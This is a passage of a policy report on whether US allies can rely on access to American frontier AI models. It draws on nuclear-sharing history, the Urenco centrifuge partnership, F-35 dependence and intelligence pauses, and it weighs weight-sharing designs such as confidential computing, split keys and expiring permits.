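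These fears are reasonable, but a ban on foreign users addresses them poorly. It would make distillation harder for a Chinese company that hides behind customers in Singapore or Germany, but the company could still use customers in the United States. It would do nothing to stop hackers from stealing the weights from Anthropic's own servers. According to Constantin, the Financial Times reported on 4 December that Anthropic and OpenAI were still vulnerable to state hackers. Anthropic did not mention protecting the weights in any of the commitments it published in June.

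The September request is the clearest case of Washington wanting to go first. The official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems before companies shared new models with partners. The reported explanation involved neither a flaw nor any suspicion that AISI would lose the model. Securing American systems first is a reasonable aim because it gives American defenders a head start.

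While allies wait for access, American agencies may learn of flaws in allied systems that the allies don't know about. Stanciuc reports that agencies including the NSA have tested Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence, so an ally cannot easily tell whether a delay serves only to protect American networks.

The thirty-day wait is also long compared with a model's useful life. It is about a third of the three-month lead that Raschka calculated for commercial models over downloadable ones, and about a seventh of the longer lead in cybersecurity.

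An ally can respond to worries about safeguards by helping to test them, and to worries about China by checking its users and protecting its data centres. But in September AISI had to wait for the new models because it was British, so better security would not have got it access any sooner.

### How much did allies lose?

The known restrictions were short. Washington withdrew the June order after 18 days, and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks at most. Less than six weeks passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal on AISI. Customers who lost Fable 5 could still use Anthropic's previous models or a competitor's, so most of them lost only the difference between the best model and the next best.

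The restrictions also met strong opposition inside the United States. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that limiting access could undercut the president's own strategy for staying ahead of China, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). American companies want foreign customers, which gives allies some protection even without goodwill in the White House. A longer ban would have cost Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, far more.

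Even a short interruption can matter a great deal if it comes at the wrong time. A hospital could manage without Mythos 5 for 18 days in a quiet month, but might badly need it during an attack that exploited a newly discovered flaw. A government also has to plan for the next interruption without knowing how long it will last, and Lutnick's final letter left the duration entirely to the Commerce Department.

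Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to develop its own. In Britain, companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for what they called the country's first fully sovereign frontier model, according to RUSI. Leicht's *The Moonshot* was another response to the June order. All of these would take years to produce a competitive model and might never do so.

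China offered a quicker alternative. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on the day CNBC reported the government's new control over partner lists. The model matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks called this "concerning" and predicted that the rest of the world would not follow American rules.

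## Can allies rely on the United States to keep sharing sensitive technology?

The American restrictions on AI models in 2026 lasted weeks, but when the United States cut Britain off in 1946 from nuclear weapons technology that British scientists had helped to develop, it took 12 years to restore full cooperation.

### How Britain lost and regained American nuclear secrets

Britain had its own atomic bomb project before it joined the Manhattan Project in 1943. In September 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to keep cooperating after the war, but the agreement did not bind later presidents. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and when a British official raised the agreement that June, the Americans could not find their copy.

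In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, which banned the transfer of secret nuclear data to any other country, with death as the maximum penalty. The arrest of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, had strengthened the argument for secrecy while Congress was debating the bill. The United States had signed a signals intelligence agreement with Britain, which later grew into Five Eyes, five months before the act, but this close intelligence relationship did not guarantee Britain access to American technology.

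Britain restarted its own atomic bomb project. In 1948 it gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used atomic weapons, and let the United States have more of a shared stockpile of uranium ore, in return for limited technical exchanges. The next year the United States offered to set aside some of its bombs for Britain if Britain cut back its programme. Britain refused and tested its first bomb in 1952.

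By then secrecy was achieving less, because the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949. President Eisenhower considered the McMahon Act a mistake, but in 1956 he had to withdraw an offer of submarine reactor technology after a dispute with Congress, partly over whether British security was good enough. Two events helped him win the argument. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which shocked Americans who had taken their technical lead for granted. In November Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb.

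Congress then allowed the government to share weapon designs, but only with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own nuclear weapons. Only Britain qualified, and it signed the Mutual Defence Agreement with the United States in July 1958. When weapons scientists from the two countries met soon afterwards, the Americans called a recess, apparently surprised by how much the British knew.

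Britain gave up nuclear material and much of its independence in return for American technology. Between 1960 and 1979 it sent the United States 5.4 tonnes of plutonium in exchange for highly enriched uranium and a little tritium. It had planned to arm its bombers with Skybolt, an American missile, but Washington cancelled Skybolt in 1962 because American forces no longer needed it. Britain bought Polaris submarine missiles instead, and its submarines still carry American missiles with British warheads.

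UK-US cooperation on nuclear weapons has fluctuated since 1958, according to *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024), but it continues. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes regular exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories, which are working on separate but parallel new warheads. The agreement governing this cooperation used to need renewal every ten years. It became permanent in November 2024, according to a minister's written answer to parliament (Pollard, *USA*, 2025).

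Britain's experience suggests that an ally gets better terms once it has something of its own to offer. Britain's nuclear programme did not have to match the American one, and in 1952 it was still several years behind. A middle power's second-best AI model would be a weaker bargaining chip than a hydrogen bomb was, because anyone can download a Chinese model that is only months behind the frontier. Its engineers' know-how might still interest the United States.

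### Intelligence for Ukraine and South Korea

On 5 March 2025, CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine as well as military aid. He attributed the pause to President Trump's doubts about Volodymyr Zelensky's commitment to peace (Bruton, 2025, *CIA director says US has paused intelligence-sharing with Ukraine*). Some Ukrainian missile operators said they had stopped receiving the information they needed to hit targets inside Russia (Daily Herald). The United States lifted the pause on 11 March, after Ukraine signalled that it was open to a 30-day ceasefire (Carleton University).

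The reason for the pause worried other allies more than its length. Governments usually cut off a partner because it leaks secrets or misuses them, and earlier American administrations had avoided using intelligence as a bargaining chip, according to Just Security's *What Just Happened*. Washington did not accuse Ukraine of leaking, so better security would not have prevented the pause. But Ukraine has no defence treaty with the United States, so Washington might treat Britain or Japan differently.

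South Korea does have such a treaty, and it lost some access for the traditional reason, a suspected leak. In March 2026 its unification minister told parliament that North Korea had a uranium enrichment plant at Kusong. Washington believed he had revealed American intelligence, though his ministry said he had used public information. The Korea Times' *US partially limits intelligence sharing with S. Korea on N. Korea-related technology* (2026) reports that the United States began withholding some satellite intelligence in early April but kept sharing information about missile launches. Later that month the two governments were working towards "normalisation", according to Bernama's *South Korea, US Making Efforts Toward 'Normalisation' Amid US Intel Curb Controversy* (2026). A South Korean government source told The Korea Times (2026) that the country had kept monitoring the North with its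 own satellites.

### What Washington controls in an F-35

In March 2025 a rumour spread that the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. No public evidence supports it. The Pentagon's F-35 office said "There is no kill switch" (Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*), and Belgium's defence chief, Frederik Vansina, said he had no indication that this was possible (TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*). A spokesman for the German arms company Hensoldt suggested that the claim might be "more than just a rumor" but did not elaborate (The Defense Post).

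The rumour of a kill switch reflects a real dependence on the United States. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst in Washington, told Breaking Defense (2025) that there was no electronic kill switch, but warned about what the United States could do by withholding maintenance, spare parts and access to its computer networks. The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025) describes the American logistics software that tracks each aircraft's condition and sends parts where crews will need them. Spare parts also circulate between the countries that fly the jet, as Vansina pointed out, so a country shut out of the system would lose parts from those countries as well as from the United States.

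Washington has expelled one ally, Turkey, from the F-35 programme. It did so in 2019, before Turkey had taken home any of the jets it had ordered, because Turkey had bought Russian air defence missiles. The dispute was about security, and it did not test how long jets already in service could fly without American support. In March 2025, Canada and Portugal openly reconsidered their plans to buy the F-35. Gizmodo reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the "geopolitical environment" and did not mention a kill switch.

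Denmark also flies the F-35, and its dispute with the United States is over territory. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out using military force to gain control of Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. That December, Denmark's defence intelligence service wrote that the United States no longer ruled out using force even against allies. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days. There is no public evidence that he threatened to ground Danish jets, but Denmark had to consider that the government seeking control of Greenland also controlled the software and parts for its F-35s.

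### Allies that tell Washington less

Some allies have become more careful about what they give the United States. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services, Erik Akerboom and Peter Reesink, said publicly that they now decided case by case what to share with Washington. DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025) reports that they were worried about human rights violations and the political use of intelligence. Neither said exactly what they withheld. Two Democratic members of Congress, Himes and Castro (2025), wrote to the American director of national intelligence that the limits included intelligence on Russia.

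The British case is less certain. In November 2025 CNN's sources said that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered American strikes on them illegal. Psaledakis, Spetalnick and Ljunggren (2025) reported that Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, called this a "false story" but gave no details. He also said that no change had impeded American operations, which could be true even if Britain had stopped sharing. The British government would not comment on intelligence and described the United States as its closest ally, according to the Washington Examiner's *UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes* (2025). Canada had told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence for the strikes, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025).

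Britain had a legal reason to stop sharing information that helped the strikes. Just Security's *The Quiet Rebalance in Transatlantic Intelligence* cites a warning by three legal scholars that continuing to share it could itself be unlawful. The article treats the reported British limit as confined to one operation, and similar limits have been lifted before. Germany suspended some internet surveillance for the NSA after the Snowden leaks and later resumed it under tighter rules. *Transatlantic intelligence ties remain strong* (Kojm, 2019) found that even the bitter dispute over the Iraq War in 2003 had only a modest effect on intelligence relations.

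The United States has reportedly withheld information from its closest partners as well. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* mentions allegations that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered American agencies in 2025 not to share details of the Russia–Ukraine peace talks with the other Five Eyes members. Day-to-day cooperation appears to have continued.

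### Bind the Americans, or do without them?

Many people who doubt American reliability still want to stay close to the United States. When asked in parliament about making Britain's forces more independent, Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, replied that the United States "remains the UK’s principal defence and security partner" (Westminster Brief). Brookings argues for strengthening mutual dependence. American AI companies need lithography machines, memory chips and materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea, and those places need American processors and models. Brookings advises against threatening to withhold these supplies, but thinks they give everyone a reason for restraint. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) also calls for contracts that forbid suppliers to withdraw AI services during a conflict.

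A contract with an American company gives an ally weak protection, because the company would have to obey an export order whatever it had promised. Congress similarly overrode Roosevelt's promise to Churchill by passing a law. Mutual dependence offers stronger protection because breaking it hurts both sides immediately, but governments sometimes accept the damage. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, for example, also interrupted service for American customers.

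Others think an ally can protect itself only with its own capability. In April 2026 Reesink said that relations with Washington were still strong but that "Europe needs to stand on its own two feet", Deutsch reports. Sweden is creating a civilian foreign intelligence agency, and some Australian experts want a classified audit of where their country depends on Washington, according to the Atlantic Council. Voters may support such efforts. Just Security cites polling in which most Europeans saw the United States less as a trusted ally than as a "necessary partner", though the polling can't show whether Washington will withhold anything.

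South Korea's satellites show that an independent capability can work even when it covers only part of what the United States provides. Independence is much harder to achieve in AI. Gupta points out that South Korea's sovereign AI models run on Nvidia chips, and Brookings reports that Noetra, a Japanese project, plans to use about 27,500 of them. Buying from another friendly country does not remove the dependence. According to Gupta, France kept the source code for the Rafale fighters it sold to India, so India needs French permission to make significant changes to them.

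American sceptics reply that allies leak secrets, regulate American companies and leave the United States to pay for their defence, so keeping control is prudent. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In its National Security Strategy, published late that year, the administration said it expects Europe to carry more of its own risk. Mark Dubowitz, who heads a Washington think tank, wrote that the United States gets "diminishing value" from its four partners in Five Eyes (Washington Examiner's *Trashing the Five Eyes alliance would be very foolish*).

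The complaint about leaks has the best evidence, from Nunn May and Fuchs to the hackers in Japan's defence networks. But Americans also leak. In March 2025 an American official mistakenly added a journalist to a group chat on the messaging app Signal, in which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained about European "free-loading". Prospect reports that the messages also contained details of targets and weapons before American air strikes. Complaints about regulation and defence spending are weaker reasons to withhold technology because they have nothing to do with whether an ally can keep a secret. If Washington withheld models to win those arguments, it would confirm what advocates of independence say about it.

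### Would a coalition without the United States be safer?

A coalition that trained its own model would not have to worry about Washington withdrawing access. However, it would still need American chips, and Brookings expects the United States to object to even a carefully presented project. A draft State Department letter to partners, which Reuters reported in August 2026, says that joining Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. It appears to be aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of allies.

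Brookings lists several ways in which Washington could apply pressure, and members could prepare for some of them better than others:

| American pressure | What it would affect | What members could do |
|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions on advanced chips | Training and running new models | Buy and store chips together in advance |
| Stricter terms in cloud contracts | Work on rented American computers | Keep software that can move to another provider |
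| Tariffs on chips and chipmaking machines | Exporters such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands | Find other customers and agree to share losses |
| Threats to security ties | Members that rely on American forces | Little in the short term |

Security ties would probably divide the coalition most. Canada could lose some access to American chips without risking invasion, while South Korea has to consider the threat from North Korea. Washington could also offer rewards, as Leicht expects. Britain turned down American bombs in 1949, when it could still expect to build its own. A member that contributed only part of a joint AI project would find a similar offer harder to refuse.

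The coalition might also lose some American help against spies. The NSA discovered the Chinese intrusion in Japan, and American codebreakers found the evidence against Fuchs. DutchNews reports that a group of northern European services, including those of Britain, France, Germany and Poland, now exchanges more raw intelligence, but European services still depend heavily on American collection, according to Just Security. Washington would have its own reasons to warn the coalition about Chinese hackers, since a stolen allied model would help China, but it would still decide how much to say and when. *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that sharing between American agencies has slowed and sometimes stopped, so American officials may not always have all the relevant intelligence themselves.

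The United States might even spy on the project. The NSA has monitored European officials before, and it would want to know how capable a foreign frontier model was. The coalition would therefore have to guard against the country that had previously helped warn its members about intruders.

For these reasons, American unreliability alone is a weak argument for excluding the United States from everything, but a better one for building a fallback model that members could run on chips they already owned. The fallback would be worth having even if it were somewhat less capable than the best American models. Members could keep buying the American models in the meantime, and Washington would gain less by threatening to withdraw them.

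## Which arrangements could let allies share with less trust?

Britain, the Netherlands and Germany agreed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together, and they have shared the technology ever since. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it, lightly for power stations or much further for nuclear bombs. A spy took some of the designs in the 1970s, but the partnership and its company, Urenco, survived. Proposals for sharing AI models face many of the same problems.

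### How three governments share centrifuges

The Treaty of Almelo, published by the UK government as *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), created a Joint Committee with one representative from each government. The committee decides unanimously and can give the partnership's company binding orders. It must approve the location of major plants and any transfer of the technology to another country. The governments promised not to use centrifuges commercially outside the partnership.

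The treaty protects members' supplies as well as their secrets. Urenco had to try to fill every order from customers in the member countries, and had to fill it if the customer's country helped pay for any extra capacity. It also built a plant in each of the three countries, so a member that quarrelled with its partners would still have working centrifuges at home.

The members matched their classification levels and agreed on minimum security standards, but each country's own agency applied them. The Joint Committee could ask these agencies for reports, so it depended on what they knew and chose to tell it.

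### How A. Q. Khan took the designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, joined the Dutch subcontractor FDO in May 1972. Laufer (2005) reports in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* that Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, without official clearance but with his employers' consent. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. Late that year Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers.

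*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the Khan affair, describes rules that failed. All three governments had to agree before a citizen of a fourth country could work on the project, but a Dutch security officer did not tell the Joint Committee about Khan, and later had to retire. Khan was cleared only for the lowest classified level, but because of a misunderstanding he worked on secret documents and took some home to translate. *Part 1* also argues that clearances were the wrong safeguard, because governments had designed them to protect state secrets, not to stop nuclear technology from spreading.

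Britain learned of the breach late, and in January 1980 a member of parliament asked why the Dutch had waited four years to report it. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, replied that a confidential Dutch report examined how far officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities (Hansard, 1980). The treaty already required members to report even a reasonable suspicion of a leak without delay, so a stricter reporting rule would probably not have helped.

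Khan needed more than two years to turn the designs into working machines, and Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978. Stolen model weights can be used immediately, so an AI project would have far less time to respond to a theft.

### Sealed machines in New Mexico

By 2013 the secret designs belonged to a separate company, ETC, which Urenco and the French company Areva owned equally. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, explain that the enrichment plants are in principle "black boxes", meaning that even Urenco and Areva, which run them, have no access to the technology inside.

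Urenco began operating a plant of this kind in New Mexico in 2010, under a 1992 treaty with the United States. The plant is the country's only operating commercial enrichment plant and can supply about a third of American demand, according to Urenco. The United States therefore relies on sealed machines from its allies for some of its nuclear fuel, which is the reverse of its position in AI.

The seal has exceptions. A few people at the American nuclear regulator and Urenco's American subsidiary received some classified design information, partly because the regulator had to know the plant was safe. A government that hosted a sealed AI model would probably want a similar exception for its own testers.

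A later treaty, the UK government's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012), does not cover the New Mexico plant. It requires the United States, as host, to use the information it receives only for agreed purposes and to pass the centrifuge technology only to the European partners. These duties continue after the treaty ends, for as long as the technology remains in the United States and is usable.

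A sealed model would be a more tempting target than a sealed centrifuge, because a thief who extracted the weights would not have to work out how to manufacture anything.

### One guarded site or several hosted copies

Allies could keep their model at one heavily guarded site and use it over a network, much as Belfield proposes for training. They would no longer have to trust every partner's networks with the weights, but they would have to trust the host country not to cut off their access. A second site in another member country would reduce that risk, as Urenco's separate plants did.

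For hosted copies, NVIDIA offers Confidential Bare-Metal, in which a developer runs and checks its own dedicated machines in someone else's data centre, and the data centre's owner cannot see into them. NVIDIA also says that Dell and SpaceXAI use its technology to protect model weights on customers' premises.

The same hardware can protect both the developer and the host. According to IT-Online, Google said it would protect its on-premises Gemini models and prevent outsiders from reading or changing customers' questions. The host should still check what the developer's software does with the host's questions, because that software runs inside the protected area.

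### What confidential computing can and cannot do

These products rely on confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data and code encrypted during use so that the machine's operator cannot read them. Without it, a model's weights are unencrypted in memory while the model runs, and a dishonest administrator could copy them.

The developer sends the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key. The host's machine then produces an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the hardware and the software it has loaded. The developer checks the attestation against a list of approved versions and releases the key only if it matches one. If the host has changed the software, for example to save a copy of the weights, the attestation will not match and the weights will stay encrypted.

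The signature on an attestation depends on secrets that the chipmaker built into the hardware, so everyone has to trust the chipmaker. For most AI data centres, that means American companies such as NVIDIA and Intel. Somebody also has to decide which software is acceptable. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that an attestation is only as useful as the authority that verifies it, and that a coalition could create a shared authority whose findings every member accepts. The developer could then cease to be the only judge of whether a host's machine is safe.

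The cost in speed is now small for running a model:

| Who measured or claimed it | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich researchers, 2025 | NVIDIA H100 | 4–8% when running models |
| Confidential.ai, a company in this business, 2026 | Up to eight NVIDIA B200 chips | 1–3% when running models, 10–13% in training |
| NVIDIA | Its current confidential computing products | As little as 2% |

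The ETH Zurich figures come from Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz's *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), and the Confidential.ai figures from Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Asad and Grunseid found that badly configured software could still lose 30–40% of performance. If training a frontier model suffered the 10–13% loss they measured on eight chips, a $500 million run would cost roughly $55–75 million more. The increase could be larger because they did not measure traffic between separate machines, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently.

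The protected area has also grown, from up to eight processors with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to a rack of 72 with its newer Vera Rubin system. NVIDIA says that Vera Rubin systems are shipping and that production is increasing. One rack can run very large models, but a frontier training run needs many thousands of chips.

Asad and Grunseid measured speed and did not test whether the protection works. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that an attacker with physical access could defeat the latest protections in Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips, which relies on those processors. Intel (2025) replied that its product was not meant to stop physical attacks of this type, and AMD took the same position.

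Confidential computing is much better at stopping hackers and dishonest administrators than at stopping a host government determined to take the weights. The supplier would still need guards, cameras, tamper-evident seals or its own staff on site, and regular checks that nobody had opened the machines.

### Keys that no state holds alone

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training. Nobody can then use the model outside approved sites until an oversight body, rather than the developer, releases the decryption key. The release could require several parties to act jointly.

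Suppose that Canada, Germany and Japan want any two of them to be able to unlock a model, but no one of them alone. Let the key be the number 42. A computer picks another number at random, say 17, and uses both to define a straight line:

f(x) = 42 + 17x

Canada receives the point at x = 1, which is 59. Germany receives the point at x = 2, which is 76, and Japan the point at x = 3, which is 93. The computer then deletes the key.

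Two points determine a line. If Canada and Germany combine their points, they can calculate that the line rises by 76 − 59 = 17 at each step, so the key, which is the line's value at x = 0, is 59 − 17 = 42. Germany and Japan, or Canada and Japan, would get the same answer. Canada alone has only one point, and lines through that point can have any value at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so nobody can learn anything about the key from a single share.

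Requiring more members to agree makes theft harder but deadlock more likely. In the table below, each member has a 2% chance each year of losing its share to a thief and a 10% chance of refusing to cooperate in a crisis. Both figures are illustrative, and the calculation treats members as independent.

| Members needed | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the others cannot unlock the model |
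|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 27.1% |

The calculation that makes requiring two of three shares look like a good compromise covers only theft of the key. Once a machine has decrypted the weights, a thief who can break into that machine does not need the key. The members also have to combine their shares inside protected hardware, because if Canada and Germany told each other their shares, both would have the key permanently. The refusals may also be related, since Washington could put pressure on two members at once.

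Members could also split a model's weights between sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a central, monitored data centre that keeps a small but essential part of the model, such as one layer, while other sites hold the rest. Weights stolen from one of those other sites would be incomplete, and nobody could run the model without the centre. The paper rates the idea as moderately feasible and estimates that it would take one to five years to develop. A country hosting one of the other sites might still train a replacement for the missing part. Its site would also need a connection to the centre for every answer, so it could not be air-gapped.

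The same paper suggests encrypting weights so that only chosen chips can decrypt them. It warns that a physical attack would probably defeat this protection unless chipmakers made the chips much harder to tamper with.

### Contracts that guarantee access

An ally that never receives a model's weights can still negotiate the terms on which it uses the model. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht proposes agreements between governments and major developers that would secure access for the state and set conditions for contracts with private companies. Leicht distinguishes three dangers that need different remedies.

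| Danger | Leicht's remedy |
|---|---|
| The supplier raises prices or offers a worse product | Avoid depending on one supplier, and build software that can switch models |
| The supplier gives its limited computing power to someone else | Use data centres in several countries, and perhaps build some at home |
| The supplier or its government ends access | Secure machines at home for national security work, and a weaker allied model to fall back on |

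Leicht thinks a country cannot fully avoid the danger of a cut-off, because running its whole economy on its own models and computers in peacetime would ruin it. Governments often propose building a national model for problems that a second supplier would solve. As a fallback, several European allies could jointly support an existing developer such as France's Mistral.

Leicht calls a cut-off a "nuclear option" that would do lasting damage to the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. That is probably true of a permanent cut-off, but the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was brief, and American companies kept their foreign customers. A contract should therefore cover short interruptions too. It could promise notice, reserve computing power, or let the customer keep using the older model. These promises would help if the company itself wanted to withdraw, but not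 if an export order forced it to.

### The same lock keeps thieves out and members in

Any design that stops a member from copying the weights also lets someone else cut off that member's use of them. A member hosting weights it cannot read has to ask whoever holds the key before moving them to a new machine when the old one breaks. If it could defeat the hardware's security to ignore a cut-off, it could also steal the model.

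| Design | Risk of theft | Who could cut a member off | Speed of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint site with remote use | Few targets, but the site holds everything | The host country | Fast if the site's managers decide, slow if every member must agree |
| Hosted copy with the developer's key | One more target for each host, which has physical access | The developer or its government | Fast, because one company decides |
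| Hosted copy with a two-of-three key | Much lower for the key, unchanged for a running machine | Any two key holders | Slower, because two governments must act |
| Weights split between sites | Lower, because most sites hold an incomplete model | Any site with an essential part | Fast once running, but every part must stay connected |
| Access contract | No extra copies | The developer or its government, despite the contract | Fast, because one company decides |
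| Full copy for each member | Highest | Nobody, for the model it already has | Fastest, because each member decides alone |

Partners can decide who may cut a member off and how quickly the cutoff takes effect. For example, they could give each hosted copy a permit that expires unless two members renew it. A seven-day permit would let the others shut down a compromised site within a week, but it would also let them cut off an unpopular member just as quickly. With a 90-day permit, a member in a dispute would have three months to negotiate or switch to another model.

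The partners could also separate permission to run the model from permission to move it. An approved site could keep running the model for a long time without anyone's consent, while each copy to a new site would need two signatures. This would suit a member that feared losing access more than it wanted extra copies. But its partners could not quickly stop that member from misusing the model, or shut down a machine that an intruder had reached.

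Speed matters more for AI than it did for centrifuges. The Almelo treaty sends unresolved disputes to arbitration and allows three months just to appoint the chairman. A frontier model could lose most of its lead in that time. An AI project could let duty officers from two countries approve urgent repairs and suspensions, and leave only less urgent questions, such as whether to admit new members, to a unanimous committee.

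### Audits, vetting, admission and exit

Partners can't tell from locks and keys whether a site's guards are alert or its staff honest. Mitch and colleagues examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including ones in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. They worked less well when the body in charge, the requirements, the checks or the penalties were weak.

Allies usually find it easier to agree on requirements than on penalties, because no government can fine another. Expiring permits would give them a penalty to use. If outside auditors found a serious weakness at a data centre, the partners could refuse to renew its permit until the host repaired it. They would need to agree in advance on which failures justified this, or a member could use a minor fault as an excuse to punish a rival. The strictest system that Mitch and colleagues describe includes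 inspections, government hacking tests and protection for whistleblowers. An AI project would badly need whistleblower protection, since employees at a careless site would probably notice its problems before any visiting auditor.

A joint vetting office could deal with the gap that Khan exploited. National governments would still do the background checks, because they hold the records. The office would keep a single register of everyone with access, including subcontractors' staff, and every member could see it and object to anyone on it. Only people on the register could get an account on the project's computers, so nobody could get in just because one security officer said nothing. But the register would be a valuable target, because a foreign intelligence service could use it to choose whom to recruit.

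New members could join in stages, as they did with centrifuges. The United States became a host in 1992 without receiving the designs. France joined through a separate treaty in 2005, 35 years after the Treaty of Almelo, and its company gained the right to use the technology while ETC kept the know-how. The Dutch parliament took two years to approve the 2005 treaty because legislators feared it would help the technology spread. An AI project could first give a new member remote use, then a hosted copy, and finally a share of the key. Each stage would depend on an audit, and the waiting periods would have to be months instead of decades.

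No member could leave the Almelo treaty in its first ten years. After that, a member had to give one year's notice and start negotiations at once. Its duty to protect secrets continued until the partners agreed on new terms. Ten years is far too long for an AI project to keep fixed security rules, but a minimum term would protect members that had paid for buildings and chips.

Split keys make it easier to end a departing member's control over the key. If Japan left the group in the earlier example, Canada and Germany could draw a new line through the same key, give themselves new points and delete their old ones. Japan's point would then be useless, even if it had kept a copy. The partners would also let the permit for any model hosted in Japan expire, and send someone to remove the machines. They could not take back what Japanese engineers had learned, so the founding agreement would have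 to specify how those engineers could use that knowledge, and for how long.
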